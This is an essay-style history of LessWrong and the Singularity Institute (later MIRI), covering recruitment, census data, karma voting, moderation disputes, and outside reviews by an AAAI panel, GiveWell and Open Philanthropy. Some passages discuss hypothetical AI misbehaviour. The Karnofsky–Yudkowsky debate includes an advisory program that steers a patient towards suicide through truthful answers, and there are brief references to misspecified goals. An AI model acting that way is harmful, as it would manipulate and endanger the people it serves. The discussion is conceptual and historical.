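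In June 2006, two months before the ban, Yudkowsky replied on SL4 to another critic, Bill Hibbard. Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that designers build a liking for human happiness into superintelligent machines, and Yudkowsky had warned that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard objected that a machine clever enough to control a galaxy could surely tell a smiley from a human face, and accused Yudkowsky of preferring "drama over reason". He also lists three rounds of his own feedback and two replies from Yudkowsky. So at least one outspoken critic got a long hearing that summer. Judging whether SL4 usually treated critics fairly would require knowing what happened to all of them.

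Loosemore remained part of the wider debate after the ban. He later argued on LessWrong, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, that many predictions of disaster assume a machine too incoherent to be plausible, and that a real machine would probably notice the flaw in its design and correct it.

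## How LessWrong recruited members and ranked them

Because anyone could register, LessWrong attracted many people who would never have joined a mailing list about the Singularity. Once they joined, their standing depended mostly on readers' votes.

### Routes in

LessWrong's first readers came from Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky had published the essays he moved to the new site in 2009. These essays, known as the Sequences, cover Bayes' theorem, common errors of judgement and ways to notice one's own confusion, and they became the site's shared curriculum. In the site's 2024 census, 41 percent of respondents had read all or nearly all of them, and 3 percent had never heard of them.

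Fiction brought in more people than the blog did. In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction, under the pen name Less Wrong, and directed its readers to the site. A quarter of the 1,636 people who answered the 2013 census had found LessWrong this way. The story was still the most common answer in 2024, nearly ten years after Yudkowsky finished it:

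| How respondents found LessWrong | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | 29% | 29% | 22% |
| Scott Alexander's blogs | 9% | 16% | 17% |
| A friend | 14% | 11% | 13% |
| A link on another blog | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| A search engine | 16% | 7% | 8% |
| There since the Overcoming Bias days | 10% | 8% | 8% |

Scott Alexander was one of LessWrong's most popular writers before he started his blog Slate Star Codex in 2013. Much of the community's attention shifted to that blog, and new readers later found LessWrong through it and its successor, Astral Codex Ten.

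The table includes only people who stayed long enough to take a census, so it understates any source whose readers soon lost interest. It also mixes recent arrivals with people who came fifteen years ago. Among the 2024 respondents who had arrived within the past year, nine came through Alexander's blogs and eight through the Harry Potter story.

How members found the site affects how much weight to give their agreement about AI. Subscribers to SL4 had usually been interested in the Singularity before they joined. People who came to LessWrong through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction probably had not been, so if they later worried about AI, it is more likely that something on the site persuaded them. However, readers who found Yudkowsky unconvincing could leave, as they could on SL4.

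Meetups mostly drew existing readers further into the community. In 2024, 16 percent of census respondents attended them regularly and 65 percent never had. Screwtape, the pseudonymous organiser of the recent censuses, who helps run meetups around the world, compared these figures with older ones and concluded that nothing anyone had tried in ten years had made much difference to attendance. Thirteen percent of respondents had found a job or an employee through the community, and 9 percent had dated someone they met there.

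### The visiting fellows

The Singularity Institute offered a much faster way in. In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong users lived and worked together in a house in Santa Clara, California. That December, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009) invited more people to come at any time of year. The institute would cover their room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but would not pay them a wage. A subscriber forwarded the invitation to SL4.

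Anna Salamon's tone was very different from Yudkowsky's in his page for programmers, which had deliberately scared people away. She asked for people who could get things done, seriously aspired to rationality and were passionate about reducing existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Her long list of optional qualities included management experience, legal training, extraversion and any difference from the typical LessWrong reader that might help an applicant notice what others had missed. Applicants only had to send a short email. In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky said that Salamon and her colleagues could work with a much wider range of people than he could.

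Recruits did not need outside credentials. When an 18-year-old who had dropped out of high school asked which skills to develop, Salamon urged him to write to her. She also recommended that he learn mathematics, physics or programming, and how to get along with people.

Several participants described their stays in comments on *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*. A Swedish software developer spent five weeks of holiday at the house working on the Singularity Summit website, an online AI forecasting tool, and papers with two other people in the institute's circle. The developer later returned, looked for a programming job nearby and planned to donate some of the pay. Another participant came back as a volunteer to help write academic papers. A reader could therefore become a colleague within weeks and soon start working towards a publication, a credential that counted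 outside the community.

The developer wrote that fellows did not have to agree with the institute, and that disagreements were discussed as thoroughly as anyone could wish. This may well be true, but asking for passion about the cause favoured believers, as the Singularitarian list's entry rules had. Paying no wage also favoured people with savings, long holidays or few obligations. The people who described the programme had liked it enough to return.

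### What the censuses found

Scott Alexander started the census, and others have continued it, according to *The LessWrong Community Census*. The number of responses has varied enormously:

| Year | Responses |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 |
| 2011 | 1,090 |
| 2012 | 1,195 |
| 2013 | 1,636 |
| 2014 | 1,503 |
| 2016 | 3,083 |
| 2017 | about 300 |
| 2020 | 61 |
| 2022 | 186 |
| 2023 | 558 |
| 2024 | 279 |

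These numbers are a poor guide to the size of the site. The peak, from the 2016 "Diaspora" survey, probably includes people who had largely stopped using LessWrong, because many members had moved to other blogs by then. Responses fell in 2024 partly because Screwtape advertised the census less during a busy December. By comparison, Alexander emails his survey to every subscriber, and he received 5,982 responses that year.

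Screwtape opened another census on 7 December 2025 and planned to publish an analysis in late January. In June 2026, LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of such posts, still listed no results from it, which leaves 2024 as the most recent year with published figures. The 2022 column below comes from *2022 Survey Results*:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 30 | 31 | 32 |
| Male at birth | 89% | 89% | 92% |
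| Work or study in computing, including AI | 59% | 56% | 58% |
| Work or study in AI | 18% | 16% | 15% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 72% | 70% | 70% |
| PhD | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| Atheist | 76% | 78% | 78% |
| Median year given for the Singularity | 2043 | 2040 | 2040 |

LessWrong's sex ratio is almost the same as in the World Transhumanist Association's surveys. Its respondents are less libertarian than the extropians. In 2024, 36 percent of them chose "liberal", 28 percent "libertarian" and 18 percent "social democrat". Libertarians came first in 2022, when people could also write in an answer, and Screwtape suspects that the write-ins took votes from the liberals.

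The average age of respondents to LessWrong's census was 27 every time from 2009 to 2014 and 28 in 2016. It would have risen by seven years if the same people had answered each time, so the site kept attracting new people. Over the next eight years, the average rose by about four years, so newcomers became either fewer or older.

About one respondent in six worked or studied in AI, and about one in ten had a PhD. Most readers were therefore amateurs in AI, as some outsiders assumed, but a significant minority were not. These figures can't be assumed to hold for 2009, when far fewer jobs in AI existed.

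In 2022, members' median date for the Singularity was earlier than the dates that at least three-quarters of respondents had given in 2016. The median is more useful than the mean here because a few people gave absurdly distant years, which pulled the 2022 mean to the year 9476. In 2023 Screwtape also asked when AI would be able to do human experts' intellectual work. The median answer was 2030, ten years before the median date for the Singularity, so many respondents seem to have expected a gap between the two.

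Another apparent change came from a mistake in the questionnaire. The median answer under the heading "Global Catastrophic Risk" fell from 65 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2024. But the 2023 question asked for the chance that humanity would reach 2100 *without* a catastrophe that killed more than 90 percent of people, so the median answer that year implied a 35 percent chance of catastrophe. Respondents were only slightly more optimistic in 2024, though some in 2023 may have answered the heading instead of the question.

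### What self-selection does to the figures

The census is a self-selected survey, and the people most involved in a site are the most likely to spend half an hour answering questions about it. Suppose LessWrong had 10,000 readers, of whom 1,000 wrote on it and 9,000 only read. If 20 percent of the writers and 2 percent of the others took the census, it would receive 200 responses from writers and 180 from the others. Writers would then make up 53 percent of the respondents but only 10 percent of the readers.

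Census respondents clearly differ from LessWrong users in general. In 2024, 27 percent of respondents said that moderators had put at least one of their posts on the front page, and Screwtape refused to believe that this was true of all users. In 2022, 172 of the 186 responses arrived in the first week, so the census mostly reached people who happened to be paying attention then.

Survey respondents also choose which questions to answer. The average IQ reported in 2024 was 137, which would place the typical reader in roughly the top 1 percent of the population, but only 66 of the 279 respondents gave a score. People with high scores are more likely to have taken a test, to remember the result and to want to report it, so the average isn't a reliable measure of how clever the readers are, though they may be unusually clever.

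A similar problem makes it hard to tell whether the community teaches its members anything. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit in Berkeley, teaches a technique called goal-factoring, in which people list the aims behind an activity and look for better ways to achieve each one. Seven of the 19 respondents who had attended its classes (37 percent) felt very comfortable with the technique, compared with 11 percent of those who had not. The classes may have worked, but as a reader pointed out to Screwtape, they may also have attracted people who already liked that kind of exercise.

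#### First-born readers

Birth order is the most striking case. Hanson's small poll of extropians had found no excess of first-borns, but the LessWrong census of 2012 found a large one:

| Number of siblings | Respondents | Share who were the oldest | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 453 | 76% | 50% |
| 2 | 240 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 120 | 45% | 25% |
| 4 or more | 58 | 50% | under 20% |

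Chance can't plausibly explain the first row. A reader suggested that age might, because some respondents' younger siblings were still too young to use the site. This would produce an excess of first-borns, but probably not such a large one. Among respondents with one sibling, about 344 were the older child and 109 the younger. For age alone to explain the difference, roughly two-thirds of the younger siblings would have to be too young to take part. The average respondent was 27, so most of their younger siblings were probably old enough.

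First-borns were also about equally common at every level of involvement. They made up 69 percent of all respondents and 71 percent of the most involved third, with only children counted as first-borns. If spending time on LessWrong had driven later-borns away, the share of first-borns should have been clearly higher among the most involved. Whatever attracted first-borns seems to have done so before they arrived or soon after, although a greater willingness to fill in questionnaires could also have raised their share.

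#### The conjunction fallacy again

In 2024 Screwtape tested respondents on the error that Yudkowsky and Loosemore had argued about in 2006. Screwtape split respondents by whether they were born on an odd or even day of the month, which made the two groups comparable even though the whole sample was self-selected. One group gave separate probabilities for a prediction about President Trump's tariffs and one about government spending cuts. The other gave the probability that both would come true.

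The average estimate was 36 percent for the tariffs, 23 percent for the cuts and 26 percent for both together. With a little over a hundred people in each group, the three-point difference between the cuts and the combination could easily be due to chance, and the median was 20 percent for both. But respondents who avoided the fallacy should normally have given the combination a noticeably lower figure. This small test gave little sign that readers of LessWrong, a site devoted to better reasoning, avoided this well-known error.

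### How karma measures standing

On the mailing lists, members had to judge one another's standing from memory. LessWrong gives it a number. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and a user's karma is the running total of the votes that other people have cast on their work. Users with more karma also cast stronger votes. An ordinary vote counts for 1 point, or 2 points once the voter has 1,000 karma. A user can instead hold the button down to cast a strong vote, whose value rises further. These are some of the steps on the scale, as set out by jimrandomh and other users:

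| Voter's karma | Value of a strong vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 16 |

Suppose that five new users each give a comment an ordinary upvote, and one user with 10,000 karma strongly downvotes it. The score is

5 − 9 = −4.

If the experienced user had cast an ordinary downvote, the score would have been 5 − 2 = 3. By holding the button down instead, one person moves the comment from mild approval to clear disapproval, and four more newcomers would have to upvote it to bring the score back to zero.

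Vote strength rises much more slowly than karma. A strong vote from a user with 10,000 karma counts only three times as much as one from a user with 100. Voting power is still unevenly spread. In the 2024 census, 207 people reported their karma, and 32 had more than 1,000. If all 207 had cast one strong vote each, those 32 people, 15 percent of the group, would have supplied at least a quarter of the points.

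The site's developers wanted good writers to gain moderate voting power fairly quickly but still have a reason to keep contributing. The obvious objection is that people who please established users gain karma, which gives them more say in who else gains it. In *eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, which runs on LessWrong's software, one user was astonished that insiders could have sixteen times the voting power of outsiders and thought this obviously encouraged groupthink. Another replied that LessWrong was meant to be a walled garden, with walls low enough to climb, and that this kept the discussion good.

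The theoretical maximum ratio in voting power between users was sixteen to one, but nobody on the Effective Altruism Forum had even 25,000 karma at the time, so the actual maximum there was about nine to one. One LessWrong member reported casting fewer strong votes as their voting power grew, and another had stopped using them because it seemed unethical to exaggerate one's own voice.

Karma measures readers' approval, which a comment can earn by being correct, funny or early, or by supporting a popular position. A person who has written competently for ten years will usually have more karma than a brilliant newcomer. LessWrong has tried to separate some of these reasons for approval by adding a second vote, for agreement, so readers can reward a good comment they think is wrong.

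LessWrong also judges posts more slowly, through an annual review. Users look back at older posts, write assessments of them and vote on which have lasted. For the posts of 2018 they used quadratic voting, in which casting two votes for one post takes four times as many points as casting one, and casting three takes nine times as many. The site published the winners as a set of books, which a computer-science newsletter reviewed. The delay gives readers time to discover mistakes, but the judges are still members of the community.

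### Moderation and the ban on Said Achmiz

Moderators can overrule the votes. The best-known case dates from July 2010, when a user named Roko suggested that a future AI, even a friendly one, might torture simulated copies of people who knew it was possible but did not help build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for five years, partly because he feared the idea would distress readers. The ban attracted far more attention than the post, and the idea became known as Roko's basilisk.

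Around 2018, LessWrong users voted on whether to archive the declining site or rebuild it. They chose to rebuild, with Oliver Habryka as head administrator. Said Achmiz, one of the most persistent critics on the new site, often asked authors to define their terms, give examples or defend a claim they had made in passing.

In *moderation notes re recent said duncan threads*, the moderators suspended Achmiz and Duncan Sabien, another prominent user, until each had agreed terms with them. They wrote that the two were probably among the five users who had drawn the most complaints since the relaunch, that both had many good qualities, and that the staff had spent hundreds of hours on how to moderate them. Some users evidently valued them. When Screwtape asked in the 2023 census for the site's most underrated contributor, nine of the roughly 110 people who answered named Sabien and six named Achmiz,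 more than named any other user, though seven nominated themselves.

On 22 August 2025, Habryka banned Achmiz for three years. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, he wrote that he had spent around a hundred hours in almost every one of the past seven years trying to make Achmiz a good commenter "by my lights", and was now "declaring defeat". The post's headings, listed by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025), include questions about why people couldn't just ignore Achmiz and whether there should be some kind of justice process.

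Achmiz objected to the description, saying that he disagreed with the moderators about what the rules of a discussion forum should be and had not failed to understand anything. A moderator later accepted much of this, describing the conflict as a clash between two cultures.

The best-known defence of Achmiz, Zack Davis's *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026), came nine months later and argued that the ban contradicted the site's stated values. Davis valued Achmiz as a check on his own reasoning: "If I can't explain it to Said Achmiz, I probably don't understand it." He thought many people who called Achmiz's questions annoying simply disliked criticism. If a question was foolish, he wrote, an author could vote it down and move on, and readers would not think less of the author for ignoring it.

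One reader tried to distinguish helpful corrections from unhelpful ones, which people in the argument had conflated. It is helpful to tell a mathematician that a sum should start from 1 instead of 0, even if the proof survives the error. It is unhelpful to tell someone who says they need to fill their car with gas that they should fill only the tank. Achmiz's supporters thought he mostly made helpful corrections, while his critics thought he too often made unhelpful ones. Others complained less about any single comment than about the time it took to deal with him, and one avoided a different community because he was active in it.

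The strongest evidence for or against banning Achmiz would be things that did not happen. Supporters of the ban point to posts that authors never wrote because they dreaded his questions, while opponents point to errors that nobody will now catch. One reader had predicted that the ban would reduce the site's value to them by about 5 percent. A year later, they reported that its value had fallen, but they weren't sure how much of the fall was due to the ban.

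As with Loosemore in 2006, the person who imposed the ban was a party to the disagreement. But Habryka acted after years of negotiation, published his reasons, and let critics attack them on his own site. Davis's post had a positive score even though most commenters disagreed with him. When someone asked why his supporters were so quiet, one reader who had voted for the post despite disagreeing with it explained that it was a serious attempt to understand an important question. So neither a high score nor hostile comments show whether readers accept an argument.

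### Where members went

Counting everyone who ever read LessWrong exaggerates its influence. Even the census includes people with weak ties to the site. In 2024, 45 percent of respondents considered themselves members of the LessWrong community, 42 percent answered "sorta" and 12 percent said no. A third had never posted or commented. Someone who wrote regularly, worked for the Singularity Institute or ran meetups was clearly a participant, but the connection may mean very little for someone who once read a few essays.

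Surveys have tracked the movement of people from LessWrong into effective altruism. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31 percent had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. By 2020 the figure was 8 percent, probably more because the movement had grown through other channels than because LessWrong's readers had lost interest. In 2016, 22 percent of LessWrong survey respondents called themselves effective altruists. In 2024, 26 percent said they belonged to that community and another 31 percent said "sorta".

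*A guide to the AI tribes*, by Michel Justen, is useful on careers in AI. Justen discloses that he works at a journalism centre funded by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety work. He describes Paul Christiano as a prolific poster on LessWrong. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers, and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His technical work would have given him a strong claim to the job even if he had never posted on LessWrong.

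Luke Muehlhauser held a leading position in the community before he gained considerable power outside it. He was the Singularity Institute's executive director when he argued with Loosemore in 2012. He later led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic until 2024.

The evidence about Greg Brockman, a co-founder and the president of OpenAI, is weaker. Justen says Brockman reportedly organised a LessWrong reading group while he worked at the payments company Stripe. That suggests real interest in the essays, but he could have organised the group without accepting what they said.

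Personal connections could matter without membership. At a party after the 2010 Singularity Summit, Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major investment within weeks. Legg had been on the Extropians list. The introduction shows that Yudkowsky knew useful people and that they took him seriously enough to listen. But DeepMind was not a LessWrong project, and Yudkowsky came to fear the kind of technology it was founded to build.

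The same care is needed with people whose association harms the site's reputation. Ziz LaSota, who founded a fringe group later linked to a series of killings, had read and commented on LessWrong, and the site and its affiliated meetups eventually banned the group. A few supporters of neoreaction, a movement hostile to democracy, took part in LessWrong's early discussions, and some writers have associated the site with the movement. But Yudkowsky strongly rejected neoreactionary ideas, and only 28 of 3,060 respondents to the 2016 census chose the label "neoreactionary".

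## Outside reviews of the Singularity Institute and its successor

LessWrong's readers used karma to rate one another. People outside the community needed another way to decide whether to believe the Singularity Institute or give it money. Between 2009 and 2025, AI researchers, a charity evaluator, a foundation and book reviewers each tried a different approach.

### The AI researchers' panel, 2008–2009

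In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell, all well known for their work on machine learning. Nobody from the Singularity Institute took part. The panel conferred by email and phone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genes.

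An AAAI panel assessed the idea of an intelligence explosion but did not review the Singularity Institute. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that members had looked at earlier writing on the subject, but did not list what they read. It mentioned Kurzweil and Isaac Asimov's robot stories, but not Yudkowsky. Overall, the panel doubted that an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" or a large-scale loss of control was likely.

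The panel relied on the professional judgement of people who built AI systems, which deserves some weight. But Horvitz and Selman gave no probability and no argument against I. J. Good's reasoning. They remarked that AI scientists found the pace of progress "somewhat disappointing". Slow progress suggests that machines able to design better machines will arrive later, but it is weak evidence about what would happen once they existed.

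Some members of the panel wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion properly, which Horvitz and Selman expected to improve understanding of how likely one was. Yet the group also proposed telling the public, before anyone had done this research, that such outcomes were unlikely. A LessWrong reader looked for the panel's reasons and could not find them in print.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist. By the time of the slides, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had started to work. Results in their own field had changed their minds, which suggests their earlier doubts had depended heavily on what AI could do in 2009.

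### GiveWell's review, 2012

GiveWell looked for charities that could show they were effective, and its readers kept asking about the Singularity Institute. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell in 2007, answered them with a review in May 2012, and Loosemore resumed his quarrel with the institute in the comments on it. Karnofsky had no technical background in AI, but he had read most of the Sequences, interviewed the institute's staff and debated its case with Jaan Tallinn, one of its donors. GiveWell supported his decision not to recommend the institute, but he said the detailed arguments were his alone.

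#### The objections to the argument

The institute wanted to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals would be good for people. Karnofsky thought an AI built on such a theory would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 percent, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the design. He reasoned that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and that by the institute's own account a small error could be fatal.

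Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute had ignored "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. He divided an AI's work into two steps. The program first calculates which action would best achieve some aim, given its data. Then an *agent* carries out that action, while a *tool* explains it to the user. If programmers can separate the two steps, he argued, they can leave out the instruction to act. People could then use a very intelligent tool safely, and could even ask it how to make a safe agent.

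Karnofsky also thought the institute's scenario required too many specific developments. Specialised programs might change the world so much before general AI arrived that work done in 2012 would be useless, and he compared some of that work to "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". He estimated a more than 90 percent chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly AI would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless. Combined with his first estimate, this leaves less than a 1 percent chance that the distinction would matter and that an AI built on the theory would turn out well.

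Some supporters told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of saving humanity justified a donation. He rejected this as "Pascal's mugging", in which a vast imagined benefit outweighs any degree of doubt. Yudkowsky, who had coined the term, also rejected such reasoning. So the institute's leaders and many of its donors apparently supported it for different reasons.

#### The replies

Yudkowsky replied that the second step was much harder than Karnofsky made it sound. A chess program can select a pawn move, but it does so by searching through billions of positions. A very intelligent tool might propose a DNA sequence to cure cancer, and no human could check that the resulting protein would work. Users would have to either trust the answer or ask for plans they could understand, and in the second case the program would need a way to measure how good an explanation was.

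Yudkowsky used a LessWrong commenter's example of how such a measure could go wrong. A patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers, accurately, that the patient will soon die whatever happens. It has predicted that the patient will despair and commit suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. The program acts on the world only by giving a truthful answer. Yudkowsky wrote that "Just make suggestions" was "just more English", and that somebody still had to turn it into safe mathematics.

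He also disputed that most software works like Google Maps. Cars apply stability control without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders too fast for anyone to approve them. He did not think the institute had been negligent in not discussing tools, because Minsky, Good, Vinge, and Russell and Norvig, who wrote the leading AI textbook, had not treated them as the obvious answer either. Citing these well-known figures was fair, since the question was whether an informed person would naturally have thought of tools.

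Muehlhauser, also replying for the institute, added that choosing between tools and agents was part of a Friendly AI specialist's job. This answers the charge that the institute's research would be wasted if tools proved safer, but not Karnofsky's complaint that the institute had published no clear case for expecting agents. Muehlhauser had conceded before publication that the institute's arguments on this point weren't clearly written down.

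#### The objections to the organisation

Paul Crowley, a LessWrong member, reposted the other half of the review for separate discussion as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*. In it, Karnofsky argued that if the institute's enormous claims were sound and well presented, it should have attracted more impressive supporters. People had pointed him to Peter Thiel and Kurzweil, but he had found no statement from either agreeing with the institute's specific views. Thiel wanted faster innovation, and Kurzweil relied on transparency and strong institutions to keep AI safe. In the discussion published by GiveWell (2011), Tallinn had cited a more relevant endorsement. Moshe Looks, an AI developer at Google, had told a conference that developers should listen to Yudkowsky.

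Karnofsky also wanted accomplishments that outsiders could recognise, such as a commercially useful invention. The institute's supporters believed they were unusually rational. Karnofsky had enjoyed the Sequences and agreed with most of them, but compared them to good essays about basketball, which don't show that their author can play. Muehlhauser questioned whether worldly success was a good measure of rationality. This doubt was reasonable, but it left outsiders with no agreed way to check whether the supporters were as rational as they believed.

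Other complaints were about how the institute was run. It published little for its size, and its staff spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. In an interview with Karnofsky (2011), staff members described a plan to assemble experts to make sense of the academic literature on subjects such as diet. In 2009, someone stole $118,803 from the institute, about 22 percent of that year's budget of $541,080. Karnofsky saw this as a serious failure of hiring or financial controls.

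The review became the most upvoted article in LessWrong's history, according to the Alignment Forum, a related site for AI safety research. Some readers said it only summarised criticisms that members already made. One reader who used LessWrong mainly for psychology and philosophy said the review had changed their mind about donating.

Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that his complaints, especially about the institute's past competence, were generally right or at least still unanswered. By then the institute had started publishing monthly updates and was moving its rationality training into a separate organisation. From 2013, under the name MIRI, it made technical research its main work. Karnofsky later agreed that it had become better run and more focused. Its new leaders had begun some of these changes before May 2012, so the review did not cause all of them.

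### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

By early 2015 Karnofsky had come to believe that AI whose aims conflicted with human values was a real risk. He explained the change in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which Open Philanthropy published in 2016. In 2012 he had assumed that any sufficiently important subject would have its own credentialed experts. Since the relevant experts did not endorse the institute, he inferred that they probably had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them. His best guess was that the counterarguments concerned tools and agents.

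Karnofsky began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked in AI. Many of their colleagues seemed uninterested in the institute's subject or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed it, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as the institute in more careful language. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed there was a problem. Karnofsky found the criticisms he read unpersuasive, and nobody he came across in the field used the tool argument. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the strong hidden counterarguments did not exist.

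Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person starts out thinking a claim is as likely to be wrong as right, and then learns that no expert endorses it:

| What the experts have done | Chance of no endorsement if the claim is wrong | Chance of no endorsement if it is right | Resulting chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied the claim | 95% | 30% | 76% |
| Hardly looked at it | 95% | 90% | 51% |

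In 2012 Karnofsky reasoned as if he were in the first row, but what he later learned in San Francisco put him much closer to the second row.

He concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. He also changed his mind about tools, because the growing success of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools.

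Karnofsky's change of mind is good evidence that the experts' silence had misled him, because his prediction about *Superintelligence* had failed. It is weaker evidence that the institute's whole argument was right. Over the same years he had come to think much better of the effective altruism community, and he acknowledged that this made him more willing to trust arguments associated with it. He also reversed only part of his 2012 judgement. In 2016 he had to decide whether MIRI's research was any good.

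### Open Philanthropy's technical review, 2016

GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures ran Open Philanthropy together, and Karnofsky was its executive director. MIRI sent it five pieces of recent work. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, partly to see what an additional researcher might contribute. It commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans.

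This was by far the most thorough of the four assessments, though the advisers weren't neutral about research priorities. According to MIRI (2016), all four advisers had recently co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which proposed a different research programme based on machine learning.

The staff separated two questions. They asked the outside academics whether the work was sound, new and difficult, and asked the advisers whether it would help make AI safe. Before any reviews came back, they also asked Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, to predict them. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, published his estimates:

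| Paper | Soares's odds of a bad / middling / good outside review | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 25% / 65% / 10% | The one outside reviewer called it an important milestone |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% / 60% / 20% | Neither outside reviewer was much impressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | 35% / 57% / 8% | Both outside reviewers thought it added little |
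| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed reviews |

The fifth piece, a result called logical induction, was still unpublished. MIRI asked for confidentiality, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it.

#### What the reviewers disagreed about

The first paper is about software that must approve its own replacement. A program might accept a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. But the new version will check proofs too, so the old one has to prove that a proof-checker much like itself is reliable. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that a consistent logical system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. The paper gets around this by assuming that a series of extremely large sets exists. With enough of them, a program that can be replaced ten times can approve a successor that can be replaced nine times, and so on.

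In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the reviewers of one paper agreed fairly well on its quality but much less on its usefulness. The outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One adviser called it the most impressive MIRI paper they knew, but rated it less promising than usual for AI safety because future AI would probably rely on rules of thumb and not on proofs. The other adviser considered it about as promising as other safety proposals.

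"Inductive Coherence" deals with uncertainty about mathematics. Nobody knows the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π after the decimal point. A sensible person would give each digit from 0 to 9 a probability of about one in ten, but standard probability theory gives the true digit a probability of 1 and the others 0, because the answer follows from the definition of π. The paper describes an algorithm whose estimates become consistent as it runs longer. One outside reviewer objected that the algorithm was far too slow, with a running time that grew doubly exponentially, and that its early estimates weren't guaranteed to be any good. Soares answered that the existing ideal methods couldn't be computed at all, so even an extremely slow algorithm was progress.

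The same reviewer had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and called their authors "smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities", though the reviewer cautioned readers to be very skeptical of this judgment. One of the advisers raised the more serious objection that a program can fail to detect a mathematical pattern and still be perfectly safe, as long as it accurately estimates its own uncertainty.

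The outside reviewers of "Asymptotic Convergence" disagreed about whether earlier work had covered unlimited delays and how hard the main results were to derive. The paper is about predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. If the result of step *n* arrives *eⁿ* steps later, a forecaster at step 1,000 has seen only six results, which makes it hard to learn whose predictions to trust. One reviewer knew of no other work on unlimited delays. The other cited earlier papers whose theorems allowed them, and said "Asymptotic Convergence" had described one of these papers incorrectly. The first reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two, while the second thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and longer to write the proof correctly.

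The more knowledgeable reviewer also found gaps in the main proof. Soares had written beforehand that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. After the review, he accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications. Peer review is meant to catch gaps like these, though they were not a disaster for MIRI, because the reviewer had suspected that the proof could be repaired.

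#### The decision

Open Philanthropy's staff compared the reviewed work to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Soares thought two disagreements explained most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and theirs. He was more pessimistic about making very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of AI people built first. Reviewing individual papers could not settle either question.

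Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget, after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. Staff wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on the problem of AI whose aims conflict with human values, which MIRI had described in depth by 2001. They also wanted to support MIRI's unusual approach in case they had misjudged it. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time it had spent on the review.

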